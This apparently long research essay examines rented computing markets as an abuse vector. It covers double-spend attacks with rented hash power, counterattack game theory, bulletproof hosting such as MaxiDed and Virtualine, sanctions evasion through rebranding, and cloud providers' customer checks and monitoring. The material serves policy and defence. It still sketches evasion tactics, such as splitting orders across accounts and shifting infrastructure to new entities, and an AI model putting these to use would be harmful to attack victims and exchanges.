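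Cloud companies cannot make up for a shortage of rentable hash power for coins mined with specialised chips. Budish estimates that all of Amazon Web Services would supply about 0.05% of Bitcoin's hash power. The estimate is based on the $65 billion of technology equipment that Amazon's cloud business owned in 2021, about five times the value of all Bitcoin mining hardware.

### What scarcity does for defenders

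*Double-Spend Counterattacks* expresses the protection from a thin market as the largest payment that is safe to accept. A double-spend is unprofitable if the payment is smaller than the attack's net cost, as calculated earlier for Ethereum Classic. If the rental price rises by 50%, the coin's price stays stable and the recipient waits for 20 blocks, payments worth up to ten block rewards are safe. If the market is so deep that the attacker's order does not move the rental price, the limit is zero however long the recipient waits.

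A large order also raises the rental price, as it did during the attacks on Vertcoin and Ethereum Classic. That warning is useful only if someone is watching and an exchange can react in time. Mining difficulty is a less reliable signal, because a double-spender mines in secret, as on Vertcoin, and the public chain shows no jump until the attack is over. *Lattice* (2026), the design paper for a coin mined on ordinary processors, argues that everyone would notice an attack by rented cloud servers because difficulty would jump, but this is true only of servers that join the public chain.

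*Lattice* also relies on cloud companies' limits on sudden large requests for machines. These can slow an attacker down, though one who uses several accounts or providers would face a separate limit on each. An attacker can also avoid renting by taking over other people's computers. *Lattice* expects its memory requirement to exclude most hacked household devices, but says it cannot fully prevent this kind of attack.

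Higher prices also bring in more sellers, which works against the defenders. Bitcoin mining was unusually unprofitable in early 2026. ForkLog quotes an estimate that daily income fell to a record low of about $28 for each petahash per second (PH/s), a thousandth of an EH/s. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) estimates that 252 EH/s of capacity was offline in the second quarter. An owner who pays $40 a day for electricity per PH/s would lose money mining at $28, but would profit by switching on for a renter who paid double that rate.

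Most of the idle hardware is old and already retired, so a few hours of high prices would bring little of it back. But even a little could threaten a small coin, since less than 1.5% of the idle capacity would match all the capacity mining Bitcoin Cash. Scarcity therefore protects a small coin least when a larger coin with the same algorithm has just crashed and left many machines without profitable work.

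### When the victim rents too

The victim of a double-spend can use the same market to try to reverse it. The original chain still exists but is slightly shorter than the attacker's. If the victim rents enough hash power to extend it past the attacker's chain, the network switches back and the victim recovers the payment. In *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, Moroz and colleagues model this contest as a series of turns in which one side either pays for another attack or gives up and leaves the coins to the other.

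In the model, every attack by either side has the same net cost and reduces the value of the disputed coins. The attacker is anonymous and loses nothing by giving up. The victim, typically an exchange, loses some reputation if customers learn that it was robbed.

As an illustration, suppose the coins are worth $10,000 at the start and lose $1,000 with each attack, and that each attack costs $3,500.

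1. If the exchange had no reputation to protect, the attacker would have the last profitable turn. The coins would be worth $4,000 on its fourth turn, which is more than the attack costs, but only $3,000 when the exchange had to reply.
2. Now suppose that giving up costs the exchange $1,500 in lost business. It would pay $3,500 to recover the $3,000, because losing $500 is better than losing $1,500.
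3. By the attacker's fifth turn the coins would be worth $2,000, so it would stop.
4. The attacker can foresee this, so its fourth turn would waste $3,500. The exchange can then count on winning with its third reply, which makes the attacker's third turn pointless as well.
5. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, including the first. The attacker never starts, and the exchange never has to pay for a counterattack.

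The victim must have the last turn worth taking. If each attack removes the same share of the coins' original value, as in this example, that condition is met whenever the reputational loss exceeds the value that one attack destroys. Here the reputational loss is $1,500, and one attack destroys $1,000.

The result depends on the contest becoming less profitable with each round. David Vorick analysed a similar contest in 2019 without that assumption and concluded that counterattacks would not deter anyone. Moroz and colleagues justify the assumption mainly by the harm that attacks do to a coin's price, but their cases give it mixed support. Bitcoin Gold's price rose after the attacks of January 2020, and Litecoin Cash's barely moved after it was attacked. They add that the assumption also holds if the price is stable and each attack costs more than the last, for instance because borrowing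 becomes more expensive.

Both sides must also be able to rent enough hash power at the same cost, which is doubtful on a thin market. If the attacker holds fixed orders, the victim cannot outbid it for that hash power until the orders expire. The machines become available again if the attacker stops renting once its chain is public. The model also leaves out an advantage for the victim, which only has to overtake a chain that is slightly ahead, whereas the attacker had to replace every block since the payment.

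An attacker who robs several exchanges at once has more at stake than any one of them, and could outlast each unless they shared the cost of fighting back. To counterattack, an exchange also needs money set aside and software that detects the attack and responds automatically. Each of the apparent counterattacks on Bitcoin Gold in February 2020 was a response to an attack that the threat of retaliation had failed to prevent.

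### Renting GPUs

Hash power is unusually easy to combine. A guess from a machine in Texas counts as much as one from a machine in Kazakhstan, so a marketplace can merge thousands of owners' machines into one order. GPU time combines this easily only when the work divides into independent pieces. Training a large AI model doesn't divide this way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A customer who wants to train one is limited to the largest group of free chips connected by fast links at a single site, however many GPUs other owners have listed.

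An hourly GPU price therefore has the same weakness as an attack-cost table. It is the price of the first chip, and the thousandth may cost more, be in a different building or not be available at all. Capacity on peer-to-peer marketplaces such as Vast.ai is mostly spread across many separate machines. A cloud company's spot capacity is more likely to be in one place, but the company can take it back at short notice. A broker may be able to find a customer a linked cluster, but a deal of that size usually involves negotiation and a contract, so it is not an anonymous spot purchase.

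The risk of losing machines grows with the number a customer needs at once. If each rented machine has a 1% chance of being withdrawn in any hour, a customer with one machine can expect to keep it for about four days. A customer with 500 loses five an hour on average and has less than a 1% chance of getting through an hour without losing any. If every loss stops the whole job for ten minutes, the customer spends most of its time restarting. In practice, a cloud company is likely to withdraw many machines together when demand rises, so interruptions would be fewer but larger.

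Shortages also raise prices most for large customers. On the straight-line supply curve, if K is 10,000 GPUs and all owners get the final price, a customer who rents eight GPUs pays 0.08% more than the quote and one who rents 5,000 pays 50% more. If a shortage halves K, the small customer's premium rises to 0.16% and the large customer's to 100%. Both also pay a higher starting price, because the owners could earn more by renting to someone else.

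Many common kinds of misuse need only small, interruptible machines. Guessing passwords is the clearest case because each guess is independent and a replacement machine can continue where the last one stopped. Attackers can also use whatever machines are available to flood a website with traffic, or to write fraudulent messages with a trained AI model that fits on a single machine. A shortage makes these activities slightly more expensive but does not prevent them.

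A double-spend also divides into independent guesses, but it tolerates interruptions less well. An attacker who loses their majority just before overtaking the public chain may lose everything they spent on rent. Training a large model from scratch on spot capacity is even harder, because it needs thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. The peer-to-peer training networks described earlier ease this limit by letting machines join and leave during a run, though slower connections between machines make training less efficient.

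A thin market can keep an attack small, but it limits all buyers in the same way, whatever they plan to do. A university that wants 5,000 linked GPUs for a weekend may fail to find them, just as a criminal would, while anyone who wants eight can probably rent them within minutes.

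## Why would a cloud company turn away a harmful customer?

A cloud company might turn away a harmful customer to protect its income from honest customers or its legal position. It doesn't need to do so to protect its hardware, since servers keep their value even when a customer uses them to attack someone.

Budish calls the trust that proof of work provides "memoryless". A network is only as secure at any moment as the hash power that honest miners are then supplying, so it has to buy its security again for every block. Reputations, brands, long relationships and collateral, by contrast, build up over time. A brand is more trustworthy than its last 24 hours of advertising alone would make it, and a firm that cheats its customers can lose the brand's whole value.

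The law adds another layer of protection. A bank robber has to overcome the guards, then face police reinforcements and the risk of prison. The police can protect many banks as long as criminals don't rob them all at once, and the threat of punishment by the courts can deter crime. Budish compares Nakamoto's design to a bank that has guards but no police or courts to support them.

Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 customers and earns $30 a month from each after costs. A harmful customer is worth $360 a year. If news of the harm drove away 2% of the others for a year, the company would lose $72,000, so it should refuse the customer if the chance of that is above 0.5%. A host with ten customers would lose only $72 on average from the same news, which is less than the $360 it earns from the harmful customer.

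However, the firm in Budish's example loses its reputation because it cheats its own customers. The victims of a misused server are usually strangers to the cloud company, and the company's other customers may never hear of the attack.

### What the company can lose

A customer who rents servers with a stolen card costs the company money directly. When the cardholder disputes the charge, the bank takes the payment back (a chargeback), and the company is left covering the cost of the attacker's computing. The company loses little more than electricity if the machines would otherwise have been idle, but it loses the full price if the attacker displaced a paying customer. Fraud therefore gives the company a reason to check payments, but no reason to refuse an attacker who pays. Payment in advance removes most of this risk, and cryptocurrency payments cannot be charged back.

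A cloud company also has to protect the reputation of its internet addresses. Security organisations publish blocklists of addresses that send spam or malware, and other networks refuse traffic from them. An address can stay on a blocklist after the rental ends, so the next customer's email may be blocked. Some defenders block a provider's whole network, so one customer's abuse could affect every customer. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, warns that blocking a whole network can also cut off legitimate traffic.

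Large clients can pressure a provider directly. CISA advises organisations to choose internet providers that act against criminal hosting, and to ask them how they handle requests to unblock addresses. A client that spends millions of dollars a year is more likely to get an answer than a victim who pays the provider nothing. But such clients care most about their own service, so the provider may not lose a contract over abuse that never affects that service.

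Legal exposure depends heavily on what the company knows. In *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, the U.S. Department of Justice describes charges against two hosting firms that include conspiracy to aid computer fraud and to launder money. The case rests on the allegation that the firms knowingly served criminals. An ordinary cloud company that acts on the complaints it receives is unlikely to face such charges. It therefore has a strong legal reason to respond to complaints, but a weaker one to look for abuse beforehand.

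Sanctions are stricter. Under the US rules summarised in Baker McKenzie's *US, UK and Australia Jointly Sanction Russian Cybercrime Service Providers*, Americans generally may not deal, even indirectly, with a sanctioned firm or with one that sanctioned parties own by 50% or more. A company can face civil penalties even if it did not know who its customer was. A US cloud company that rents servers to a reseller therefore risks breaking the law if a sanctioned host is behind the reseller.

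### When tolerating abuse pays

The company has to weigh these losses against the customer's payments, the cost of an investigation and the chance of suspending someone innocent. A server that attacks others may belong to an honest business whose security has failed. Legitimate traffic can also look criminal. CISA gives the example of content delivery networks, which serve websites from many locations, so their traffic can resemble that of criminals who keep changing a site's address to avoid blocking.

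A company that cares only about money should act when its expected private loss exceeds the margin it would earn plus the cost of enforcement:

q × L > m + c + (1 − q) × w

- q is the chance that the customer is harmful.
- L is the company's own loss if it keeps a harmful customer.
- m is the margin it would still earn from the customer.
- c is the cost of investigating and suspending the account.
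- w is the further cost of suspending an innocent customer, such as refunds and lost goodwill.

Suppose the customer would bring in another $90, an hour of investigation costs $60 and a wrongful suspension costs $300. If there is a 50% chance (q) that the customer is harmful, the company acts only if L, its loss from keeping a harmful customer, exceeds $600. If a detailed complaint raises q to 90%, the threshold falls to $200. Such a complaint gives the company more reason to act because a wrongful suspension becomes less likely and because evidence that the company knew about the misuse can increase its legal exposure.

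The condition does not include the victim's loss. If an attack costs a hospital $1 million and the hosting company $150, the company in this example keeps the customer even when it is 90% sure the customer is harmful. The hospital's loss affects the company's decision only if a court, regulator, blocklist operator or client makes the company bear part of that loss.

The size of the account also affects how a company responds. An hour of investigation costs as much as two months' margin on a $30-a-month customer, so a company may ignore minor complaints or forward them to the customer. Forwarding a complaint can help an honest customer fix a hacked server, but it also alerts a criminal. Investigating a large account costs little relative to its margin, but suspending it puts much more revenue at risk.

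### Spot marketplaces and lasting relationships

The table compares a typical spot marketplace with a cloud company that deals with the same customers for years.

| | Spot marketplace | Cloud company with lasting customers |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller knows | The machine's owner knows almost nothing about the buyer. The operator sees the order and sometimes checks identity. | The company has account, payment and usage records. For a large contract, it also knows the client's business and finances. |
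| What the buyer stands to lose | Any prepaid balance, and an account that is easy to replace | Reserved capacity, working systems, good contract terms and a known name |
| Who bears the harm | Exchanges and coin holders after a majority attack, and owners whose machines can mine little else; otherwise strangers | Mostly strangers, and other customers if their addresses are blocked |
| How fast service can be cut | The operator can cancel an order quickly, but the attack may last only hours. | The company can cut access at any time, but an investigation may take longer than the attack. |

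The second column describes the relationship between customer and provider, not the type of company. Someone who opens a cloud account today to use for one weekend has as little to lose as a buyer on a marketplace. An attacker who uses one of the stolen accounts that the Institute for Security and Technology describes has even less to lose, because the attacker benefits from the owner's good record while the owner bears the risk of losing it.

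### A marketplace built for abuse

Bulletproof hosting firms rent out servers and knowingly ignore complaints about their customers' crimes. Researchers had mostly studied these firms from the outside until Dutch and Thai police seized the servers of one, MaxiDed, in May 2018. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues analysed more than seven years of MaxiDed's records, including 14,702 server orders, in *Platforms in Everything* (2019). They compared these with police wiretaps and archived copies of the firm's website, and found no sign that the owners had falsified the records.

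MaxiDed was a marketplace that owned almost none of the servers it sold. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers from legitimate hosting companies and ticked boxes to show which kinds of abuse they would allow. MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. Customers did not know the merchants existed. The merchants bought a server only after the customer had paid in full, and the hosting companies usually saw only an ordinary retail purchase.

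This design shielded MaxiDed from most of the losses that deter a cloud company from serving harmful customers. Customers paid in advance, which protected it from unpaid bills. It had no internet addresses of its own to protect, since each server used an address from the legitimate company that supplied it. Its customers also wanted a provider that tolerated abuse, and 66% of paying customers had bought a server that explicitly allowed it.

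When a supplier suspended a server, the customer got no refund for the remaining days. In one exchange, MaxiDed offered to switch a suspended server back on for a $300 "abuse fee". In another, a customer admitted to running attack software, and an administrator reinstalled the server's operating system so the customer could continue. Legal exposure was the main risk MaxiDed could not pass on, and police eventually arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator.

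Permission to commit abuse was cheap. The median price of a physical server was $146 a month with permission and $95 without, a markup of 54%. For virtual servers, which share a physical machine, the prices were $35 and $25, a markup of 40%. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that competition kept prices down, since customers bought only about a fifth of the 14,931 offers that allowed abuse.

MaxiDed's profits were small too. It kept about $280,000 of its $3.4 million in revenue, or about $19 per server order, before paying for staff, offices and equipment. Its costs included $399,000 in bills left unpaid by DepFile, a file-sharing business that the same people ran and that hosted child sexual abuse material. Without that debt, the profit would have been about $680,000, or $46 per order.

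The researchers conclude that even a small rise in costs might make such a business unsustainable. That is plausible for a firm that depends on its hosting income, but less so for MaxiDed. The marketplace lost $306,000 in 2017, according to the study, but its owners had a reason to keep it open because DepFile made $4.4 million in profit on servers it rented through MaxiDed.

### How abuse spreads across hosting companies

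MaxiDed's merchants used servers from 394 hosting companies. Of these companies, 15 supplied half of the abuse-allowing servers that MaxiDed sold, and 57 supplied 80%. The two largest merchants, who together made 89% of the abuse-allowing offers, shared only five of those 15 companies.

This concentration does not show that the 15 companies were careless. The study counts servers without adjusting for each company's size, and a large, cheap host would attract many criminals even if it handled complaints well. The merchants could also move to hundreds of other companies. The researchers think the merchants concentrated on a few suppliers for efficiency and moved on when one became harder to deal with, perhaps because complaints had built up.

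The kind of abuse a merchant allowed was closely related to the price and the length of the lease. The table groups servers by the riskiest activity the merchant allowed. Prices are medians for all offers, while the other columns cover servers that customers rented.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Cut off early | Servers rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 4,831 |
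| Pirated files, streaming, adult sites | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 1,437 |
| Layered private networks, file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 2,834 |
| Spam software, gambling, counterfeit medicines | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 3,792 |
| Scanning the whole internet | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 558 |
| Faking the source of traffic, as in flooding attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 804 |

Hosting companies cut off about 20% of all servers sold with permission for abuse early, compared with 16% of those sold without it. This small difference understates the companies' efforts for two reasons. Customers also abused some of the servers sold without permission, and customers with riskier plans chose shorter leases, which left less time to catch them. Dividing each rate by the median lease gives roughly 5% a month for servers sold without permission and 19% a month for those that allowed faked traffic,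 so companies do seem to have reacted faster to the most disruptive abuse.

But their reaction cost the customers little. Among customers who rented the riskiest servers and lost them early, the median loss was six days, worth about $35 at the median price. With a 19% chance of losing the server, the expected loss was about $7 on a $174 lease. A customer who treats servers as disposable can easily afford that, although the figure excludes the effort of setting up again elsewhere.

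Blocklists had little effect either. In 2016, no blocklist flagged more than 85 of the 985 MaxiDed addresses in use, and in 2017 none flagged more than 40 of 906. One list did better with website names, flagging 696 of 3,573 in 2017, but blocking a name mainly hurts the website's owner rather than the hosting company.

The researchers checked public records for ten servers at each of 22 reputable hosting companies and found a record of resale for only 24% of the servers. None of those records identified MaxiDed. Complaints about abuse therefore counted against the legitimate company's network, which carried so much honest traffic that its overall record could still look good.

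Payment companies put more visible pressure on MaxiDed. PayPal became much harder for it to use in 2015, and by early 2018 MaxiDed had stopped accepting PayPal and turned to cryptocurrency. Direct bitcoin payments made up $1.3 million of its total revenue.

### Sanctions and official guidance since 2025

Governments have tried to deter bulletproof hosting by sanctioning the firms that provide it. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a hosting company registered in London, on 20 May 2025 for enabling Russian cyberattacks and information manipulation. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* reports that the company prepared for the sanctions. It began moving its Russian infrastructure to another provider in April. After a leaked EU document appeared in the press on 8 May, its parent company set up a new entity, PQ Hosting Plus, to hold its network resources. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof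 Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that this entity reused a phone number from the original business.

Nine days after the sanctions, the parent company announced a new name, THE.Hosting. Its terms of use named a Dutch firm, WorkTitans, that presented itself as a recruitment agency. The EU had mentioned the parent company in its decision but had not sanctioned it. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective" because the services continued with no lasting disruption. Despite the new name, Dutch financial-crime investigators raided the business on 22 May 2026, according to NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough* (2026).

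Aeza Group reacted in a similar way to US sanctions in 2025. On 20 July, the security company Silent Push detected some of Aeza's internet addresses moving to a network run by a firm called Hypercore. The US, Britain and Australia announced sanctions on Hypercore and another Russian host, Media Land, in November, according to SecurityWeek's *US and Allies Sanction Russian Bulletproof Hosting Service Providers*. Aeza could therefore use the new network for about four months before those sanctions were announced.

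Media Land also faces criminal charges, which the US Department of Justice made public on 14 July 2026. The indictment names three people from St Petersburg and alleges attacks on 42 victims in 21 states, with losses of more than $62 million. The US government is offering up to $10 million for information about the group's links to foreign governments. Media Land had used servers in the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and China, so legitimate suppliers in those countries may have had more to fear from the law than defendants living in Russia.

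Sanctions work best against a firm with a name, property and banking relationships that it cannot replace. A host that can change its name within days loses much less, but its suppliers still risk penalties if they keep serving it. The suppliers also find it harder to recognise, because checking a customer's name against a sanctions list does not reveal who secretly owns a new company.

The CISA guidance, published in November 2025, focuses on those suppliers. It says that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell capacity from legitimate companies that may not know what they are supporting. Blocking a host's network number, which identifies its network to the rest of the internet, works only temporarily because the host can get a new number in two to five business days.

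CISA suggests that internet providers agree on a code of conduct and write it into their contracts for exchanging traffic. If a network hosts criminals, the others could block its malicious addresses for 90 days, then ask for confirmation that the abusers have gone. If nothing has changed, they would repeat the block. CISA also recommends customer identity checks.

A binding code would make a host bear a loss when its customers harm outsiders, which the condition above does not do. However, the guidance is voluntary, and a provider that blocks traffic may lose business to one that doesn't. CISA also expects that pressure on bulletproof hosts could drive criminals to legitimate companies that respond to complaints. Those companies would then see more abuse, but they would be more willing than bulletproof hosts to stop it.

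*Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that US authorities seized Virtualine's website in October 2026, and that the host had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments researchers had tracked that year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) quotes one of Virtualine's advertisements: "Virtualine ignored more abuse than your last three therapists." A reputation for tolerating abuse can therefore help a host attract criminal customers.

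Virtualine also advertised a protection plan for customers whose servers had attracted official requests, under which it would move them to a shell company and switch the servers back on. Police in three countries had told it about sexual images of children on one customer's site, but it kept the site online and helped the customer build another. The second site was still running when the authorities announced the seizure of Virtualine's domain. The seizure had closed Virtualine's sales website but had not shut down all its servers.

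Authorities have also targeted other services that criminals rent. In May 2026, European police took down the infrastructure of First VPN Service, which helped ransomware gangs hide their location, and the US sanctioned it in July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

Seizing a host's servers can threaten its customers too. In October 2026, Dutch police took dozens of machines belonging to an unnamed bulletproof host from a data centre in Limburg. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the seizure gave police information on more than 3,000 customers, whom they are now trying to find. Those customers now risk criminal prosecution as well as the loss of a few prepaid days.

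## How do providers check customers and limit what they can do?

After an account opens, the provider learns more about the customer from payments, machine use and any complaints, and it can change what the account is allowed to do as it learns.

Suppose a student and a criminal open accounts at the same cloud company. The student wants eight GPUs to train a small AI model, and the criminal wants a few servers to send fraudulent email.

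### Opening the account

Both customers enter an email address and click a link in a confirmation message, which shows only that they can read mail at that address. The company then texts each customer a code, which ties the account to a phone number. Criminals can get phone numbers in bulk, but the numbers cost money, and the company may notice when several accounts share one.

A payment card is better evidence of a customer's identity because a bank has already checked its holder. The provider can compare the billing address with the customer's other details and with the country they are connecting from. This can catch a stolen card, but not a criminal who pays with their own. Customers who pay in cryptocurrency avoid the check.

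The small hosting firm HOST-C asks customers, in its *Service Suspension Rules, Malicious Activities & Other Policies*, to register and pay from their normal internet connection. Using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a customer's location, may trigger an automated fraud check. The firm may then review the order by hand, suspend the service and ask for proof of identity. Criminals have reason to hide their location, but so do people who live under censorship, and some employers require staff to connect through a VPN.

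AI agents can now complete much of an ordinary online sign-up, so a finished form and a confirmed email address are weak evidence that a person opened the account.

### Identity documents, company records and sanctions lists

The company may also ask for a passport or driving licence, sometimes with a live photo for comparison. Some providers ask only when something looks wrong. Mining Rig Rentals, for example, may then demand photo identification, proof of address, the customer's place of employment and, from Americans, a Social Security number. Honest customers have to trust the company to keep this information safe.

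A business can supply its registration records instead. Under the *Terms of Service* (2024) of Nebius, a specialist GPU cloud, anyone who signs up on behalf of a company confirms that they have the authority to do so. This is only a promise, but it may help Nebius in a later dispute. These terms cover access to Nebius' services through software rather than the rental of chips.

Registration records can also hide who really controls a company. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to the US Department of Commerce, recommends that providers ask large customers to name their key staff and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company.

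The provider can compare all these names with sanctions lists. This catches a sanctioned party that uses its own name, or a company that discloses a sanctioned owner. It can also delay an honest customer who shares a name with someone on a list.

Identity checks are particularly useful against people who come back after a suspension. HOST-C forbids customers from opening new accounts to get around a suspension, but a provider that knows only a customer's email address can hardly enforce such a rule. Identity checks also make other limits harder to avoid. If each account can rent eight GPUs, someone with fifty accounts can rent 400, unless the provider can tell that all fifty belong to the same person.

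### Low limits and advance payment

A quota is the most that an account can rent at one time. At Amazon and Google, a new account's quota for the most powerful GPUs is often zero, so a student who wants them has to apply for an increase, explain what they are for and wait. The application gives the company a stated purpose, which may be untrue, and time to examine the account. A criminal who doesn't need GPUs can skip this step and start immediately.

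Very large customers have to deal with the provider's staff. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that renting more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiation because the chips were scarce.

Providers can also block functions that criminals often abuse. Mail servers pass messages to each other through a channel called port 25, and Amazon and Google block outgoing traffic on it by default. This block is the first control that seriously hinders the criminal in the example. It also inconveniences honest businesses that want to run their own mail servers, and it does not stop fraud committed through other messaging services.

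Advance payment protects the provider from unpaid bills, but it deters misuse only if the customer stands to lose the money. Misuse of an account pays if:

v × T > c

- v is the criminal's gain per hour after paying the rent.
- T is the number of hours before the provider suspends the account.
- c is the cost of setting up the account, including any deposit the criminal loses.

If the criminal earns $2 an hour and spends $30 to set up the account, misuse becomes profitable after 15 hours. Suspension after 48 hours would leave the criminal with a $66 profit, but losing a $100 deposit to the company would turn that into a $34 loss. Suspension after ten hours would cause a $10 loss even without a deposit. A deposit would also burden the student, who might wait weeks to get it back, whereas faster detection affects only the customers it flags.

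The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) recommends that auditors check whether a service's customer-facing software interfaces have controls such as default quotas, automatic slowing of excessive requests and blocks based on a customer's behaviour. Such an audit can confirm that the controls exist and work as designed, but it does not measure how much abuse they prevent.

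### Monitoring

Billing records show how many machines an account rents and for how long. They can reveal sudden changes, such as when a customer who has spent $40 a month on a website for years starts 20 GPUs overnight. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a developer who uses far more computing power than its stated project requires.

Network traffic shows where a server sends data and how much, even if encryption hides the content. A flood of traffic to one website stands out, as do attempts to connect to thousands of unrelated machines. Power use shows how hard a machine is working, but a GPU that runs at full power all day could be mining cryptocurrency, training a model or rendering a film, so the provider needs other evidence to tell these apart.

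Amazon Web Services and other cloud companies already look for cryptocurrency mining, which their terms restrict. According to Heim and Egan, Amazon detects it from the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among customers, so it does not have to enter the customer's system.

Monitoring can catch a criminal who passed every check at sign-up, but most of the customers it flags may be honest. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million accounts are harmful, and its software flags 95% of them and 1% of the rest. It flags 950 harmful accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so more than nine out of ten flagged accounts are honest. The company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% to flag only about 100 honest accounts. Otherwise it needs staff to review the alarms, or a milder response than suspension, such as asking customers to confirm that the activity is theirs.

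### Complaints, suspension and appeals

Providers can learn from complaints what a rented server did to someone else, which they may be unable to see themselves. The *Abuse Policy* (2026) of Unihost, a hosting firm, defines abuse to include violations of other people's rights as well as threats to the firm's own systems. It allows Unihost to act on complaints and on violations it finds itself. However, complaints usually arrive after the harm has begun, and some are mistaken or malicious.

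A provider's response to misuse can depend on how the customer has behaved. Under its January 2026 policy, Akamai may suspend or end a service after repeated violations or a single material one. It may consider whether the customer is willing and able to comply, including what the customer does to find and remove prohibited content. Akamai can therefore treat a business with a hacked server more leniently than a professional spammer.

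Suspension stops the harm from that server, but an honest business may lose its website until it can persuade the provider to restore it. Customers with a known identity and a long record have more evidence to offer in an appeal than a new customer who gave only an email address. HOST-C may also end the service of customers who do not answer its verification requests in time, which could include someone who is on holiday.

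### How practice differs between providers

The table gives examples of controls documented by two large cloud companies, a specialist GPU cloud, a peer-to-peer GPU marketplace and a hash-power marketplace. The dates matter because providers often change their rules.

| Provider | Documented controls | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Restricts cryptocurrency mining and looks for it from outside the customer's system | 2023 |
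| Akamai | Takes reports of abuse through a public form; can suspend a service after one material violation | January 2026 |
| Nebius | Requires accurate, up-to-date account details and an adult account holder; may limit the rate of requests | August 2024 |
| Vast.ai | Provides for collecting names, addresses, telephone numbers and payment details, much of it supplied by the users themselves | 2025 |
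| NiceHash | Takes payment in advance, can refuse or limit orders and requires identity checks for all users | Terms of November 2023; identity checks from November 2024 |

The large clouds have an advantage in monitoring because they run the machines and the network themselves, whereas Vast.ai runs a marketplace for machines that belong to its hosts. NiceHash now has the strictest identity requirement in the table, although its customers never get access to a machine that could send spam or attack a website.

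### NiceHash's checks

Even before NiceHash required identification, its 2023 terms banned malicious attempts to gain more than 50% of a network's hash power. The terms also allowed the company to refuse or cancel orders, limit their size and restrict orders from certain places.

It could also suspend an attacker immediately and freeze the money in their account. But buyers pay for hash power as it arrives, so an attacker may have little money left by the end of an attack. For breaches in general, the terms provided for a warning and eight days to fix the breach, which is longer than most of the attacks described earlier lasted.

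NiceHash made identification mandatory in November 2024, according to Kryptex. From 4 November, unverified users could not deposit or withdraw money. From 12 November, NiceHash would stop all mining on their accounts, so the requirement covered machine owners as well as buyers.

NiceHash moved its headquarters to Zug, Switzerland, the following month. Yellow's *Mining Giant NiceHash Shifts Base to Switzerland, Eyes MiCA Compliance* (2024) presents the move as part of an effort to meet regulatory requirements. In 2025, NiceHash's chief executive, Hozjan, defended identity checks in mining as legally necessary and a way to attract investors, but did not mention majority attacks.

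There is little evidence of how well the checks work against such attacks. By 2022, NiceHash was using the company Sumsub to check customers' identities. Financial IT's *NiceHash Lowers Security Incidents by 80% with Sumsub* (2022) reports that the two firms announced an 80% fall in security incidents. Sumsub sells these checks, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also may not cover the most relevant misuse, because a customer who rents hash power to attack someone else's coin does not necessarily breach NiceHash's own security.

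By identifying customers, NiceHash could add up the orders of a buyer who had split an attack among several accounts and compare the total with the size of the target network. However, CoinGeek reported that in the 2020 dispute over Ethereum Classic, NiceHash said neither it nor any miner working through a pool could technically detect a majority attack.

The Vertcoin attack showed that this overstates the difficulty. To check each pool's work against the public chain, NiceHash would need an up-to-date copy of the blockchain of every coin its buyers mine, and it would have to allow for innocent mismatches, such as a pool that is one block behind. It still could not know in advance what a buyer with a majority of a coin's mining power planned to do.

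Strict checks at one marketplace can also send customers to another, such as Mining Rig Rentals, that does not routinely ask for identification.

### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

Providers could find out most directly what customers are doing by reading their code and data, but this would expose trade secrets and private information. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to make such inspection technically impossible.

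Heim and Egan list signs that a provider can observe from outside to detect AI training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a US executive order at the time. The first is the size of the job. Such a run would take about 48,000 NVIDIA H100 chips 60 days at 40% of their top speed. That is roughly 70 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $350 million at $5 each.

Providers already count chip-hours to bill customers. Heim and Egan suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this run would reach after 30 and 48 days. But a bill does not show how efficiently the customer uses the chips. At full speed, 28 million chip-hours would be enough to reach the threshold, so a provider that assumes 40% of full speed could react too late to an unusually efficient customer. A large bill may also come from many small jobs rather than a single training run.

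The provider therefore has to distinguish training from other work, especially inference. The table summarises the main differences Heim and Egan expect.

| What the provider observes | Training a large model | Inference for many users |
|---|---|---|
| Type of cluster | Many chips with fast links between all of them | Smaller groups, which can be in different data centres |
| Traffic to and from the cluster | Little | A constant flow to many internet addresses |
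| Traffic between chips | Heavy across the whole cluster, often in regular bursts | Heavy mainly within small groups |
| Changes over time | Steady work with irregular interruptions | Regular falls when demand is low, such as at night |

The bursts occur because each chip typically processes part of the training data, then combines its results with the other chips' results to update the model. The chips therefore tend to do the same kind of work at the same time, which can also show up in their power use.

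Heim and Egan expect these signs to be highly accurate for the largest training runs, but they did not test them on real workloads and give no error rates. They base this expectation largely on the size of the runs, because fewer than a dozen organisations were training at that scale and those organisations generally worked closely with their providers.

Screening customers by size first also reduces false alarms. If only 50 customers use enough chips to be tested and ten of them are training large models, a test that wrongly flags 5% of the others produces two false alarms. Testing a million small accounts at the same error rate would produce about 50,000.

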